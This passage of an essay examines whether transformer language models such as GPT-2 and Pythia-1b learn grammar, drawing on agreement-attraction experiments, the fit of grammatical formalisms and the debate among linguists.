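Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, connected this theory to GPT-2. They found that GPT-2 assigns lower surprisal (the negative logarithm of a word's probability) to an ungrammatical verb if a distractor noun matches it in number, just as people read such a verb faster. They also related the spread of GPT-2's attention over the nouns to competition between those nouns in human memory. Timkey and Linzen later reproduced human interference effects in a network with one attention head, without the hand-chosen cues of earlier theories.

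But the similarity is weaker than it appears. The surprisal of "are" depends on a lookup made before the model reads the verb, when the query has no plural cue yet. Attention from "are" reflects a later lookup. Distractor errors also don't require attention heads. *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All Agreement Attraction Effects* reports that recurrent networks reproduced the main human result in three of six experiments.

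Models and people also sometimes differ in which distractors mislead them. English speakers make more agreement errors after "The statue in the elf's gardens" than after "The statue in the elves' garden"; "gardens" could be a subject, but "elves'" could not. Turk and Neu found the same pattern in GPT-2. Making "garden" plural lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by 2.01, compared with 0.54 for making "elf's" plural. In German, people make more errors when the distractor's article could also mark a subject, but the model showed almost no difference. In Russian, some singular nouns look like plurals and mislead people, while the models seem to rely more on the surrounding sentence, which makes clear that the noun is singular.

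Linguists usually distinguish a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it, which lapses of memory and attention can disrupt. By this standard, an error rate alone can't show that a model lacks a grammar. In one test that Futrell and Mahowald report, GPT-2 preferred the correct verb for every plural subject and 79% of singular ones, while people got 85% right on the same task. Wilson, Zhou and Frank (2023) found in *Subject-verb agreement with Seq2Seq transformers* that larger versions of T5, a model that turns one text into another, did better but still made errors.

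There is a stronger reason to credit people with a rule, however, because someone who writes "the key to the cabinets are" can usually see the mistake on rereading it. According to *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), models trained only to predict text seem unable to judge explicitly whether a sentence is grammatical, even though their probabilities distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

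For such models, the evidence has to come from the sentences they get right. Pythia-1b usually chooses the correct verb for both phrases in pairs like "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", whereas a model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose a plural verb for both. Pythia-1b's remaining errors are therefore better evidence that it applies an agreement rule imperfectly than that it has no such rule, though they don't show whether the rule refers to subjects or to a combination of cues.

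### Fitting a grammar and having one

Even if the first four premises were true of a single model, people could still disagree about the fifth because they use "grammar" in different senses. In the weakest sense, a grammar is a description that fits what the model writes. Pareschi (2026), in *From Dependency to Compositionality*, analyzed 2,922 sentences from four language models using Combinatory Categorial Grammar, and the method covered 97.7% of them. Pareschi does not claim that the models use this grammar internally. The same analysis would work if the models had copied the sentences from a book, so a good fit is little evidence of how they produced them.

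In a stronger sense, a grammar is a mechanism that computes grammatical structure and affects the output. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1b is part of such a mechanism, but researchers haven't shown how the model determines which noun is the subject. The circuit also covers only one of the many rules that a grammar would have to apply together.

In the strongest sense, a grammar is a rule that generalizes without limit. No physical system can apply such a rule to sentences of any length, but some systems have a procedure that would keep working if they had more memory. For example, a table of every sum up to 99 + 99 gives the same answers as adding digit by digit and carrying, but only the second method extends to larger numbers when given more paper. A model that handles two nested clauses but fails on five could resemble either method. Comparing models with different numbers of layers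 could help distinguish the two, but only if the models use the same procedure at each nesting depth they can handle.

### Phrases and pairs of words

Dependency grammar is only one way to describe a sentence. It is unusually easy to compare with attention because both relate pairs of words, but the comparison leaves out structures that don't consist of pairs.

Many linguists describe sentences in terms of phrases. In "The keys open the door, and so does the card", "so does" stands for "open the door", which suggests that the verb and its object form a unit. A dependency tree has no separate unit for them, because "keys" and "door" both depend on "open", and the verb with everything that depends on it makes up the whole clause.

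In Combinatory Categorial Grammar, "open the door" has the type S\NP, which means it becomes a sentence (S) when a noun phrase (NP) comes before it. "The keys open" has the type S/NP because it needs a noun phrase after it. Pareschi argues that this formalism suits next-token models better than dependency grammar because its types record what an unfinished sentence still lacks. A model about to predict a verb needs this kind of information in its query.

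A single attention score can't represent a phrase of three or more words as a unit, but the vectors it compares may already combine information from many words. After several layers, the vector at "door" could record that a verb and its object have just ended, and a later query could match that information. The score's limitation isn't evidence that the model lacks phrases, but it does mean that even a perfect match with dependency links would leave much of what linguists call syntax untested.

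### Discrete rules in a continuous system

Attention scores can take any value, while a traditional rule of grammar either applies or doesn't. Boleda argues that this contrast is misleading because networks can show both graded and all-or-nothing behavior. They can do so because they contain nonlinear functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that changes gradually near zero but is almost flat at both ends.

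An attention head can spread its attention over several words in one sentence and put nearly all of it on a single word in another. With two words, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. A difference of 0.5 divides the attention 62 to 38, while a difference of 5 divides it 99.3 to 0.7.

Boleda calls processing "near-discrete" when a small part of the network plays an interpretable causal role in handling one piece of linguistic information. In one example, changing a single neuron's activation at the word "supported" in an older translation model turned the French translation from past to present tense. Boleda also cites the signal for grammatical number that Gemma uses in both English and Spanish.

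On the other hand, several components of a network often perform the same function, and most components perform more than one. Boleda cites an estimate that about 90% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Small respond to more than one kind of thing, but emphasizes the other 10% because nothing in the design forces a head to specialize.

This is a reasonable account of how a continuous system could come close to following rules, but some of the evidence doesn't meet Boleda's own definition. Clark and colleagues found attention heads in BERT that match grammatical relations, but they didn't test whether those heads affect predictions. Boleda also admits the definition is fuzzy.

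Grammar isn't fully discrete. English speakers accept both "A group of students is crossing the street" and "A group of students are crossing the street", because "group" is singular in form but refers to several people. A model that gives both verbs substantial probability matches English usage. Graded attention or predictions therefore don't always mean that a model has failed to learn a rule.

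### The dispute among linguists

Futrell and Mahowald believe that language models have learned real grammatical structure, but that this doesn't make linguistic theory unnecessary. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a "real pattern", which can explain and predict behavior even if it doesn't correspond to any single mechanism. Beliefs are an example. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese, although most have never thought about it and probably have no particular brain state for it.

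"Subject" could be the right description of what a model tracks even if no entry in any query-key matrix represents it. Futrell and Mahowald add that anyone who requires a circuit that implements a rule exactly won't find one in a brain either. They accept that models' internal parses can be wrong and don't always generalize as people do.

This view makes it easier to say that a model has a grammar, but harder to say that its query and key matrices contain one. If the pattern is a property of the whole network's behavior, the matrices may contribute to it without encoding any syntactic role by themselves.

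Some linguists reject the idea that the learned geometry could amount to grammar. Futrell and Mahowald quote Bolhuis and colleagues, who call language models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and learn from strings of words, whereas human language builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system can learn from strings and still represent hierarchy, just as children learn language from sound without representing only sound. Probabilistic grammars can also be hierarchical. This reply refutes the claim that models can't have a grammar, but it doesn't show that any particular model has one.

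Lidz and Howitt make a different objection in *LLMs are not children*, arguing that formal linguistic theory explains the character of human languages and the course of children's learning better than the limited success of language models does. They could be right even if a model has a complete grammar of English, since that grammar might explain little about either.

A related worry is that a network flexible enough to learn anything would also learn English, so its success would be uninformative. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2024 experiment they coauthored, in which models learned English more easily than any of several altered versions that break the usual patterns of human languages. The models still learned some of these versions fairly well, which critics take as a sign that they differ fundamentally from people. But people may be able to do the same. In a 2003 experiment that Futrell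 and Mahowald also cite, participants learned a version of Italian with supposedly impossible rules about as quickly and accurately as real Italian.
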